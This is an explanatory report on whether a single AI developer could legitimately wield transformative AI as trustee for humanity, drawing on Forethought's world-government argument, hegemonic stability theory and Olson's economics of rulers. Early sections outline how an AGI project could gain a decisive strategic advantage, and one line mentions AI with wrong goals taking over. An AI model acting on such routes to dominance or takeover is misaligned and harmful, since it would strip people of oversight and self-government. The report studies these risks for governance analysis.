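# Could one developer legitimately build transformative AI as trustee for humanity?

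## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Companies and governments are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of the work people now do, including scientific research. If one organisation built it long before the others, that organisation would hold great power over people who never chose it. Could it hold that power legitimately, as a trustee for humanity? A trustee holds power for the benefit of others and uses its own judgement within the duties it owes them. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued over versions of this question for centuries, mostly about empires and rulers.

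"Developer" here means whichever organisation builds the AI, whether a company, a state programme or a consortium of states. Suppose one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, and its lead is growing because its AI does most of its research. Its newest model can design drugs, find flaws in the software that runs power grids and do the work of most office staff. The developer must decide who gets access and on what terms. It could sell to anyone who pays, or only to customers in its home country. It could give the drug designs away and charge banks heavily, or keep the model to itself and compete with its former customers. Whatever it chooses, some people will be richer and safer than others, and few of the people affected will have had a say.

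Smaller decisions of this kind have already come up. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. Anthropic then took both down for all users. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Fable 5 became widely available again at the end of the month, but Mythos 5, the more powerful model, went only to US organisations that the federal government had approved. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, temporarily limited its new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

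### Transformative AI, and a single power at the top

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under Karnofsky's more detailed test, an AI system would probably qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of the world's wages. It would also qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that transforms the economy, or if it drove a change of that size through surveillance or weapons.

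Transformative AI is a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can, or superintelligence, which far exceeds people in nearly every field. A system that could only read papers and design experiments might be transformative if it sped up technological progress enough. The bar is still very high, and an app that changes how people order taxis falls far short of it. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

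The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" describes the most extreme position a developer could reach. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Its position would resemble that of a national government over its towns. If two towns quarrel over a river, they can go to a national court that neither can overrule. A singleton would provide such an authority for quarrels between countries, which currently have none above them.

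Bostrom's concept of a singleton does not specify who rules or how. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. A singleton could end arms races and other contests that separate powers cannot stop by themselves. But Bostrom thought that a bad one might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough. It would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better, as may happen to a badly run state today.

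A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. The advantage is only a capacity, so a developer could have it and decline to create a singleton, which is a state of the world. A singleton could also come about by agreement, without anyone seizing a lead. Bostrom suggested that a singleton created before a breakthrough might share the benefits more equally.

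### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) contains an argument that the first project to build AGI could come to govern the world without anyone having planned it. Forethought, a research organisation, published the note in January as work in progress. The argument runs as follows:

1. The project decides what its AGI obeys. If developers can make an AGI follow instructions at all, they must choose whose instructions count. A written constitution for the AGI will be unclear in places and will need amending, so the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word. The board then controls the AGI and also the systems built after it.
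2. The AGI speeds up AI research. If the effect is large enough, which Forethought calls an intelligence explosion, superintelligence follows soon after.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage unless others check it quickly. Forethought imagines it automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army in a short time, disarming other powers without bloodshed and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence.
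4. There is then a moment at which the project determines what happens next for the world. It might hand power back, for example by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or giving them to political leaders. Whether to do so would be the project's own choice.

The last step matters most for legitimacy. Even giving the power away would be a decision that one organisation took for everybody.

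In Forethought's account, how likely all this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of progress. Speed matters because the faster the technology moves, the more a given lead in time is worth. A year's lead means very little in bridge-building but already means a good deal in AI, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace there at about twice the earlier rate. Scale is how long the rapid progress lasts, which matters because followers catch up if it stalls after a few months. Concentration is how far the project can manage without outsiders. Anthropic, for instance, depends on Amazon for most of its cloud computing, and a report by Amazon researchers about a way round Fable 5's safeguards set off the government's order in June. A partner like that can watch the developer and could presumably cut it off.

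Forethought says that nobody can rule out very fast, sustained and concentrated progress, but does not predict it. It also lists other possible outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors catch up, AI with the wrong goals takes over, or countries coordinate their response. The third step looks like the weakest, because an AI can design a weapons factory much faster than anyone can build one, and other states would probably respond in the meantime. Much of the argument therefore depends on the word "quickly".

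Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely of the organisations that might build AGI to become a world government. The company's own state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control of it, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. The events of June fit this view. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying with the order although it disagreed with the decision. This is decent evidence about companies today, but much weaker evidence about a company with superintelligence, because the state would have to notice the danger in time and still be stronger than the company when it did.

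A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips, until they got access to the weights. A consortium of states would be harder to threaten, since it could include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought concedes in a footnote to the same text, reposted as *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, that pushing for government-led development might concentrate power even further, because governments have fewer checks on them than companies do. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought tentatively prefers an international project. So if a dominant developer emerges, it may well be a state, or a company that a state has taken over.

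### How close the leading developers are

As of December 2026, no developer is in this position, as far as public evidence shows. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, found the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmark tests. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. These models also cannot yet replace most workers. Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met its standard for an employee.

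The leading developers were also closely matched earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a site where people vote between pairs of answers. In March, Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 times in 100.

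However, a developer can have a lead that public scores don't show. Parekh notes that an unreleased OpenAI model predicts text better than any model the company sells, by OpenAI's own measure.

A year's lead would be large by current standards. Epoch AI found that the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. At that rate, a year's lead would be 24 points, the distance from GPT-5 to the best public models of late November. But a long lead does not bring dominance by itself. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI puts the widest gap at 14 months. Few people would say that the United States could have dominated the world through AI at that point. The year's lead in the opening example would be dangerous only if AI progressed much faster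 during that year than it did when the gap was 14 months.

### What the developer supplies and what it charges

Whether other people gain from a dominant developer depends partly on what kind of benefit it supplies. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be prevented from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce for others. For example, a street lamp lights the road for everyone who walks past, and the tenth walker gets as much light as the first. An excludable good, such as a cinema seat, can be withheld by the supplier from people who do not pay or obey.

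AI can produce both public goods and excludable ones. If a developer's model finds a flaw in software that the whole internet relies on, and the developer publishes the repair, that repair is close to a public good. Access to the model itself is excludable, as foreign users discovered in June. Whoever can withhold something that others badly need can ask for obedience as well as money.

In economics, rent is income beyond what someone would need to be paid to provide a service, which they can take because of a position of power. Suppose a river has only one ferry. The owner would run it for 2 euros a passenger, which covers the boat, the fuel and a fair return, but charges 10 because the nearest bridge is a day's walk away. The extra 8 euros are rent, and competition from a second ferry would remove most of it.

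The leading AI companies compete on price. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reported that Anthropic had priced its November models 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during a price war. A sole developer would have no competitor pushing its prices down. Not all of a high price would be rent, though, because some of it would pay for research, which is expensive on this scale.

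### Three questions that people run together

In this report, legitimacy means the right to exercise power over others, and perceived legitimacy means only the belief that someone has that right. For example, a man in a high-visibility jacket collects parking fees at a village fair. Drivers pay because they take him for a steward, so he has perceived legitimacy. If he just bought the jacket and turned up, he has no right to the money, whereas a real steward has that right even if every driver resents him. Similarly, a developer with a billion contented users has shown that people like its product and perhaps that they trust it. Theories differ on what would give it a right to decide for them.

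Three questions about the developer in the opening example therefore need separate answers: whether it would do good, whether others could hold it accountable, and whether it has the right to decide for them.

Suppose the developer cures several cancers and gives the treatments away. Despite this enormous benefit, people outside the developer may still be unable to learn how it chose which diseases to work on first, appeal against the choice, or replace the people who made it. The benefit also doesn't give the developer the right to make that choice. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient without asking wrongs her even if the operation cures her.

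A developer can also be stoppable without being accountable. Accountability requires that others can judge a power-holder against a standard, get the information to do so and impose a penalty. In June the US government could impose a penalty. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it had not made the order public, and Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, but said that this order did not meet that standard. Users in Lyon or Nairobi lost access and could hold neither the company nor the government accountable.

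Making a developer fully accountable would not settle whether it has the right to build transformative AI on humanity's behalf. A bus company that loses its licence when its buses run late is accountable for its timetable, but that does not give it a say in where the town builds its schools.

The right to decide does not guarantee good results. An elected council may be entitled to build a stadium, and voters may be able to remove the council afterwards, but the stadium may still stand empty. A democratic world republic in charge of transformative AI could have a far better claim to decide than any company and still decide badly, and its citizens would have no better-run neighbour to copy or move to.

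## Why a dominant power might supply public goods

A developer far ahead of its competitors might pay for things that benefit everyone, even if it were not generous. Scholars of international politics have studied this possibility in states. A hegemon is an actor so much stronger than the others that it can set and enforce the rules between them. According to hegemonic stability theory, the world economy is most likely to be open and stable when one state is a hegemon, and likely to break down when none is. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a history of the debate, notes that Robert Keohane, the political scientist who named the theory in 1980, did not agree with it.

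### Kindleberger and the 1930s

The theory began with Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), Kindleberger tried to explain why the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long. He concluded that no country had taken responsibility for the system as a whole. Britain had done so until 1913 but could no longer afford it, while the United States could afford it but did not want the job. The passage that Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote from the book gives a leader three tasks:

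- **Keeping its market open to goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere.** In a slump every government is tempted to keep out imports to protect jobs at home. If they all do it, exporters everywhere lose their customers.
- **Lending abroad for the long term when business is bad.** Private investors tend to lend freely in a boom and stop in a slump, when borrowers most need the money.
- **Lending cash in a panic.** A bank can own plenty of sound loans and still fail if all its depositors want their money on the same day.

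In 1931 nobody performed the third task. A banking crisis began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre. It spread to Berlin, because German banks had deposits in Vienna, and then to London, where merchant banks had lent to German firms, and to New York. Investors also began to suspect banks elsewhere, because they could not tell which ones were safe. Eichengreen and DeLong think this crisis arguably turned a serious recession into the worst economic catastrophe of the century. A lender with enough money might have stopped it in Vienna, and countries that contributed nothing to the rescue would have benefited too.

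Kindleberger later took a broader view of what a leader supplies. His 1981 list also includes well-defined property rights, an international money and stabilised exchange rates (cited in Hausken and Plümper, *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, 1996).

The 1930s are weak evidence for a general law. Kindleberger had only one period of British leadership, one of American leadership and a disastrous gap between them, and Cohen reports that even this pattern looked weaker once historians studied it in detail. The reasoning behind the proposed law has held up better.

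### Why one actor may pay for everybody

Kindleberger thought of economic stability as a public good, and the economist Mancur Olson had already explained, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), why people often fail to supply such goods even when all of them would gain. For example, a street lamp on a dark lane might cost 100 euros a year and be worth 50 euros a year to each of the twenty households there. No household will pay 100 euros to get 50, so the lane stays dark, even though the lamp would be worth 1,000 euros a year to them together, 900 more than it would cost.

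The households could share the bill at 5 euros each, but each would do better still if the other nineteen paid, since the lamp would light its doorstep anyway. Someone who enjoys a public good without helping to pay for it is a free rider, and when everyone hopes to be one, nobody provides the good.

Now suppose a hotel on the lane receives 15% of the benefit, because its guests arrive at night. The lamp is worth 150 euros to the hotel, so it will pay the whole 100 euros and still be 50 euros better off. Its neighbours will get 850 euros' worth of light for free. Olson calls a group with such a member a "privileged group". In general, an actor that receives a share *s* of a total benefit *V* will pay the full cost *C* by itself if *sV* is greater than *C*. On this lane, the share has to be above 10%.

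How dominant an actor must be therefore depends on the price of the good. If the lamp cost 600 euros, only someone with more than 60% of the benefit would buy it alone. Self-interest can also lead a dominant actor to supply some public goods and leave out others that are well worth having. A second lamp at the far end of the lane might cost 200 euros and also be worth 1,000 in all, but if the hotel's share of that benefit is 150 euros, it won't buy the lamp, and a net gain of 800 euros is lost.

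Large actors also have more reason than small ones to organise joint efforts, as Keohane pointed out in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), and they tend to pay more than their share. In their economic theory of alliances, Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that the largest member tends to carry a disproportionate part of the cost.

A developer could be in the hotel's position. If its business runs on software that the whole internet uses, it may gain enough from finding and fixing that software's flaws to justify paying the full cost itself, regardless of who else benefits.

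### Krasner and Gilpin on the leader's own interests

Kindleberger described leadership as a responsibility that a country takes on. The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin thought a hegemon maintains an open economy because it profits from one.

*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976) assumes that states want national income, economic growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises almost every country's income, but it also exposes workers to foreign competition, and moving them from one industry to another causes unrest. A large, advanced country suffers least from this because trade is a small part of its economy and its skilled workers can change jobs more easily than peasants can. Openness also helps it grow for as long as it keeps its technological lead.

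A more open trading system also gives a large country more power over smaller ones, though this effect is less obvious. Suppose that trade with a small neighbour makes up 2% of a large country's economy but 40% of the neighbour's. Both would lose if the border closed, but the neighbour would suffer far more, so the large country can threaten closure to get its way on other matters. Krasner thought that a hegemon could "entice or compel" others to join an open system by offering access to its huge home market, or by withholding grants and undercutting a weaker country's exporters in other markets. He considered military force an inefficient way of changing economic policies, and unlikely to be used against medium-sized states.

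When Krasner compared the theory with six periods of trade history since 1820, it fully explained three of them.

Gilpin extended the theory to explain historical change. In his account, powerful states build an economic order that serves their interests, and that order lasts only until challengers appear. As other states grow stronger, they try to change the rules, and they keep trying for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose.

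Kindleberger and the two political scientists make different assumptions about other countries. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, call Kindleberger's the collective-goods version. It assumes that all countries would gain from a stable, open economy and fail to get it only because each waits for others to pay. In the security version, countries may not want openness at all. A government might refuse a treaty that made its own country 5% richer if it also made a hostile neighbour 20% richer, because the neighbour could spend the difference on its army. A leader could not overcome that refusal by paying for the open economy, because free riding would not be the cause.

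### Who pays and who gains

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one, a distinction that is useful for judging a dominant power. A benevolent hegemon supplies the public good itself, while weaker actors contribute little or nothing and receive much of the benefit. A coercive hegemon makes the others contribute, much as a government collects taxes, and can take a larger share of the benefits.

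Coercion does not necessarily leave the weak worse off. Suppose the hotel can force its neighbours to pay. It might divide the bill in proportion to the benefit, paying 15 euros and collecting 85, which would leave the neighbours 765 euros better off than without the lamp. If the hotel collected 500 euros, it could buy the lamp and keep 400 as rent, and the neighbours would still be 350 better off. If it collected 900, they would be 50 worse off than without the lamp.

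The lane is lit in all of these cases, so a visitor who saw only the light could not tell whether the hotel was a benefactor, a fair tax collector or a racketeer. Similarly, the fact that a dominant state keeps trade open, or that a dominant developer keeps software safe, does not show how it treats the people who depend on it. To judge that, one would also have to know what it takes from them and what they would have without it. Olson's later work examines what makes a ruler stop at 85 euros or go on to 900.

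The two strands also lead to different expectations about a hegemon's decline. If a benevolent hegemon weakens, everyone has reason to worry because it may stop supplying public goods, whereas the subjects of a coercive one may be relieved. Snidal thought hegemonic stability theory owed its appeal to its attractive implications about distribution, and those belong mainly to the benevolent strand.

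Snidal argued that both strands must assume that the benefits are public goods and that the other states cannot act together. He thought the second assumption probably fails.

### Small groups in place of a hegemon

In the earlier example of the lane with twenty equal households and no hotel, no household can afford the lamp alone, but a few could buy it together without waiting for the rest.

| Who pays for the lamp | Benefit to those who pay (euros) | Cost (euros) | Left over for them (euros) |
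|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with 15% of the benefit | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| One of twenty equal households | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Two of twenty | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Three of twenty | 150 | 100 | 50, or about 17 each |

Three households together gain as much as the hotel did alone, and they also have leverage over one another. If one drops out, the other two only break even, so they have little reason to continue, and the one that left will probably lose its light. The hotel lacks this leverage because its neighbours know it will pay regardless of what they do. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "k-group" for a set of actors small enough that each can make its contribution depend on the others'.

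Snidal used this reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion from Kindleberger's. Suppose the hotel's share falls from 15% to 9%, and a restaurant opens next door and also receives 9%. Each now gets 90 euros' worth of light, so neither will pay for the lamp alone, but splitting the bill leaves each 40 euros ahead. The restaurant can no longer free-ride, and the hotel pays half as much as before. Snidal's formal models showed that a hegemon's decline could improve both the overall result and its distribution. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, considered Snidal's defence of this idea ill-founded but built a different model that also supported it.

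Deciding who joins the group is difficult because each of the twenty households would rather be among the seventeen that gain 50 euros without paying than among the three that pay and gain only 17. Hausken and Plümper analysed this problem with game theory and found that several combinations of payers can be stable, but each actor prefers one in which somebody else pays. Households may therefore agree that three of them should buy the lamp and still disagree for months about which three.

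Keohane made the best-known case for cooperation without a dominant state in his book *After Hegemony* (1984). His first point, as Cohen summarises it, was that nothing in Olson's reasoning limits leadership to a single state. His second was that states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that one of the three households stops paying, and the other two cover the bill for a year and then give up. The cheat gets 50 euros of free light that year and no light afterwards. If it had kept paying, it would have gained about 17 euros a year, caught up after three years and then pulled ahead. A household that plans to move away in the spring will cheat, but one that expects to stay will probably pay.

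International institutions make this kind of bargain easier to keep, because clear rules and shared information expose cheating sooner. But Keohane still thought a hegemon helped create them. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) describes his view that the institutions are themselves a public good, which a hegemon provides free of charge and other states can keep using when its power fades.

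Keohane's book appeared when most specialists believed that American dominance was ending, so the next few years looked like a test. When Webb and Krasner checked in 1989, the open economy had survived, and world trade was still growing faster than output. But American power had not collapsed either. The United States produced about 40% of the output of the OECD, the group of industrial countries, in both 1970 and 1986, and Keohane later conceded that his book's title was premature. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argued that a group of great powers had taken over the American role in the mid-1970s. If Bailin is right, this is a real case of the three households, but because the group still included the United States, it is weak evidence about a world without a dominant member.

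The political scientist Joanne Gowa defended the older theory in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), arguing that these critics had overstated their case. Small groups can replace a hegemon, but they face problems of trust and information that a single provider avoids. States have to guess what other states will do, and each knows things that the others do not. On the lane, the three households must trust one another to pay and must be able to tell a cheat from a neighbour whose cheque is late, while the hotel can order the lamp itself.

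### When the supplier can withhold the benefit

Much of what a hegemon offers can be withheld from particular countries, unlike the light from a street lamp. John Conybeare, another political scientist, objected in 1984 that free trade is not a public good, because a government can shut out one country's products while admitting another's. He also argued that a hegemon may have the strongest incentive to exploit weaker countries. Suppose one country buys half of the world's coffee and taxes coffee imports. Its people drink less, and growers have nowhere else to sell so much coffee, so the price they receive falls and they bear part of the tax. A small country that tried this would only make coffee more expensive for its own people.

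Gowa replied that a hegemon which thinks about the long run may hold back to protect its reputation. One parallel in Gowa's notes is "limit pricing", in which an established firm charges less than it could to keep competitors out of the market. Gowa adds that this may not work, since potential competitors understand why the price is low.

Gowa's reply is reasonable for most states and firms, but it only holds if there are competitors to discourage. A developer that others could still catch would have a reason to treat its customers well. That reason would disappear if its lead became too large to close, which is also when people would need it most.

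Hausken and Plümper answered the other half of Conybeare's objection. They argued that an open economy is neither a pure public good nor a pure private one, because keeping someone out takes political decisions, monitoring and enforcement, all of which cost money. As long as nobody goes to that expense, openness works much like a public good. Sometimes governments make a benefit public on purpose. Under the "most-favoured-nation" rule in trade treaties, a tariff cut that one member grants another goes to all members, including those that offered nothing in return. The political scientist Kenneth Oye pointed out that nothing about trade itself requires this. Governments tolerate the free riders because bargaining separately with every country would cost too much.

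Given this objection, one can ask how much it costs to keep people from using a dominant supplier's products, instead of sorting those products into public and private.

### Why a larger hegemon may get less cooperation

Stone and colleagues built this cost into a mathematical model of a hegemon and several smaller states that interact over repeated rounds. In each round, the hegemon chooses which states should contribute to a public good and how much effort they must make. The required effort and its cost are the same for every chosen state, but larger states produce more with it. All states benefit from the total. If a chosen state fails to contribute, the hegemon suspends supply for several rounds, then resumes it.

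Two conditions limit what the hegemon can ask. A member must be large enough for its own contribution to make a noticeable difference to what it enjoys, or it will prefer to cheat. And members must believe the threat to stop. For the smallest member, whose size is *s*, the threat is credible only if

*s* ≥ (1 − δᵀ)(*C* + *h* − *a*ᶜ⁻ᵇ)

In this formula, *h* is the hegemon's size, *C* is the combined size of the other contributors, *a* is the effort demanded, and the exponents *b* and *c* set how fast output and cost rise with effort. *T* is the number of rounds for which supply stops, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a benefit next round relative to the same benefit now.

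If the hegemon grows and nothing else changes, the right-hand side rises, and small states escape the threat. A large hegemon produces much of the good itself, so it would lose a great deal by stopping and very little by letting one small state cheat, and the small state knows this. During the Cold War, for example, Monaco did not have to worry that the United States would abandon it to the Soviet Union for failing to contribute to the common defence.

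Stone and colleagues then simulated 25 types of international system, drawing 2,000 examples of each and testing every example with hegemons of 50 different sizes. As the hegemon grew, it demanded more effort from a smaller coalition. In worlds of many small states, the contributors made up 44% of the combined size of the non-hegemonic states under the smallest hegemons, but only 32% under the largest. In worlds with fewer, more equal states, their share fell from 62% to 54%.

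The hegemon can deal with free riding in two ways. The first is to build institutions, which the model treats as a fixed cost that speeds up the game, so that a cheat enjoys one round of free benefits before punishment instead of two. Hegemons above a certain size find this worthwhile because free riding hurts them most. The second is to bear the cost of excluding states that don't contribute. Every state then contributes, and the hegemon can demand its preferred amount. Larger hegemons prefer exclusion. Some will build institutions instead if exclusion is costly enough, but the very largest, and those that can exclude at low cost, do not.

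Stone and colleagues concluded that the generous American policies after 1945 were what really needed explaining. They attributed this generosity to the Soviet threat, which made it too dangerous to shut allies out.

How far this damages the original theory depends partly on the model's assumption that no state, not even the hegemon, gains by supplying the good alone. This assumption excludes the hotel example. Where one actor would gain by supplying the good alone, Olson's reasoning still holds, and others can free ride without endangering the supply. The model applies to goods so expensive that even the strongest actor needs help.

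The rule of equal effort matters too. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that if the hegemon could set a separate quota for each country, the hegemon would be better off and every country could take part. They considered this unrealistic for treaties, which usually follow general formulas. It is much more realistic for a developer, which can offer each customer a different price.

A dominant AI developer would probably be a very large hegemon that could exclude others very easily, at least from its AI models, as the shutdown in June suggests. If the theoretical model is a fair guide, such a developer would sell access on its own terms and have little reason to build shared institutions around it. Published software repairs are close to a public good, so the developer would either pay for them alone, if its own gain covered the cost, or have trouble getting small users to contribute.

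### Supplying order and having a right to rule

Gowa thought hegemonic stability theory's worst flaw was its neglect of politics between states that have no government above them. The theory and its critics try to explain when someone will supply order and who will pay for it. Their arguments don't address whether the supplier has a right to rule, a question that arises even where there is a government.

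Kindleberger preferred that states hand some of their economic sovereignty to international institutions rather than rely on one country's leadership. Of the good outcomes he could imagine for the years after 1973, he found this the most attractive but perhaps the least likely. Gilpin suggested that supplying public goods helps a hegemon make its power acceptable to others, but this acceptance would give the hegemon only perceived legitimacy.

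## When a dominant actor provides and when it extracts

A hotel that can force its neighbours to pay for a street lamp might collect 85 euros from them or 900, depending partly on what it would lose by taking too much. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, concluded that even rulers who care only about their own income often have reason to take less than they could.

### Roving and stationary bandits

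Suppose a valley has no government and gangs of bandits pass through it. Each gang takes everything it can carry, because the next gang will take whatever it leaves. The farmers soon plant only what they can hide, so there is little to eat or steal. Olson called these gangs roving bandits.

Now suppose one gang settles in the valley and keeps the others out. If it takes the whole harvest this year, nobody will plant for the next. It does better to take a regular share and let the farmers keep the rest, and it will even pay for an irrigation ditch if its share of the larger harvest covers the cost. This gang is a stationary bandit, and its theft becomes something like a tax. It has what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in total output large enough that it gains when its subjects prosper.

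The farmers are better off than before, although they never chose the gang and it does not care about them.

### How much a selfish ruler takes and what it builds

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this story into a mathematical model. A ruler takes a share *t* of everyone's income. The higher the share, the less reason people have to work and invest, so total income falls. In a simple version, total income is 100(1 − *t*), and the ruler's revenue is

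*R* = *t* × 100(1 − *t*)

The ruler's revenue is highest at *t* = 0.5, where people produce 50, the ruler takes 25 and they keep 25. At *t* = 0.6 the ruler would get only 24, so a self-interested ruler takes no more than half.

The tax rate also determines how much the ruler spends on public goods. The ruler pays the whole cost of a road but collects only the share *t* of the extra income, so it keeps building until another euro of spending adds only 1/*t* euros to total income. At a tax rate of 50%, that is 2 euros. The ruler will build a road that costs 10 million euros and adds 25 million to income, because it collects 12.5 million. It won't build one that costs the same and adds 15 million, although the country would be 5 million better off. The hotel follows the same rule when deciding whether to buy the lamp, with its share of the light in place of the tax rate.

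A majority that rules a democracy can be just as selfish and still do less harm. As Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, explains, its members also earn money in the market, so they lose when the economy shrinks. Suppose that a majority earns 60% of all market income and takes 20% of everyone's income for itself. It gets the tax plus 60% of the remaining 80%, so its stake in total income is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

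It stops investing where a unit of cost yields 1/0.68, or about 1.47. That is enough to get the second road built.

This majority would do better if it stopped taking the 20%. Under the income formula above, it receives 68% of 80, or 54.4. Without the tax, it would receive 60% of 100, or 60. McGuire and Olson call a majority in this position "super-encompassing", and they proved that it redistributes nothing to itself and taxes only to pay for public goods. Since it then bears 60% of their cost and receives 60% of their benefit, it keeps building until another unit of cost yields roughly one unit of income.

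An autocrat has no market earnings, so its only stake in the economy is the share it takes in tax. Anything that increases this stake leads it to provide more and also to extract more. The table shows how its choices change when people find it harder to avoid the tax.

| Total income at tax rate *t* | Best rate for the ruler | Ruler gets | People keep | Ruler stops investing where a unit of cost yields |
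|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100(1 − 2*t*), easy to avoid | 25% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4 |
| 100(1 − *t*) | 50% | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 100(1 − 0.625*t*), hard to avoid | 80% | 40 | 10 | 1.25 |

The ruler in the last row would build the road that adds 15 million, and its people would keep 3 million of that. But they would keep less than the people in the middle row until the ruler's public goods raised total income from 50 to 125.

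A dominant AI developer with a large stake in the world economy would therefore have a strong reason to keep power grids and payment systems running. How it treated people would depend more on where the stake came from. If the developer owned shares in thousands of ordinary businesses, it would resemble the majority, because overcharging those businesses would reduce the value of its own shares. If its income came from charging for a model that nobody could replace, it would be closer to the autocrat.

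The model also assumes that rulers want money. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave much like profit-maximising businessmen. A ruler who wants to remake society may ruin the harvests he taxes. Developers can also have aims other than money. One that wanted to cure diseases might give away drug designs that a profit-maximiser would sell. Another might have a fixed idea of how people should live and impose it even at great expense.

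### Time and the chance to leave

Stationary bandits behave well only if they expect to stay in power. Olson pointed out that a ruler who expects to rule only briefly gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. For example, a merchant ship worth 1,000 gold coins might bring in 50 a year in tax. A king who expects to reign for thirty years would collect 1,500 by leaving the ship with its owner. One who expects to lose power within ten years would collect at most 500, so he takes the ship.

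AI developers have had short reigns so far. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, June 2026) predicted that many other companies would match Anthropic's strongest model within 6 to 12 months. A developer in that position might raise its prices while it can, or use the model to compete with its own customers before they have an alternative. The comparison with the king is imperfect, though, because a company that loses its lead usually stays in business and still needs its customers' trust. The temptation to exploit a lead would be greatest if the developer thought that a few months of dominance could make it permanent, or that a government was about to take the model away.

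A secure lead would remove the need to hurry, but it would also remove the competitors that customers could turn to. The chance to leave protects people in the first row of the table, who keep 37.5 of their 50 because the ruler knows that a higher tax would drive income away. The lower tax also leaves them with fewer public goods, since a ruler with a stake of only 25% builds very little.

A developer's customers can leave by switching to another model. The best freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the newest, so the developer should not be able to charge customers much more than those months of progress are worth to them. That protection will weaken if progress speeds up. Switching also does not protect people who are not customers, such as a translator whose employer replaces her with a model, or a country whose neighbour has bought AI weapons.

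### Whose support the ruler needs

Even the most powerful ruler needs some people to obey. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, argues that the number of such people largely explains how rulers spend money. In this account, called selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, such as a few generals in a military dictatorship or roughly half of the voters in a democracy.

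Suppose a leader has 1 million euros to spend on staying in power. If her coalition is ten generals, she can give each 100,000 euros. If it is a million supporters, she can give each only one euro, and would please them more by spending the money on clean water worth five euros to each person. Water is the better way to buy support once the coalition exceeds 200,000 people. People outside the coalition can drink it too, although she did not provide it for their sake.

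The size of the selectorate also matters. If the ten generals come from a pool of a thousand interchangeable officers, a general who joins a coup has about a 1 in 100 chance of being one of the next leader's ten, so he will stay loyal for fairly little money, and the leader can keep the rest.

The reasoning is plausible, but it is hard to show that coalition size matters separately from everything else about democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's statistical method did not separate the two, and that many of its results no longer held once the method was corrected. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ran new tests and defended the theory.

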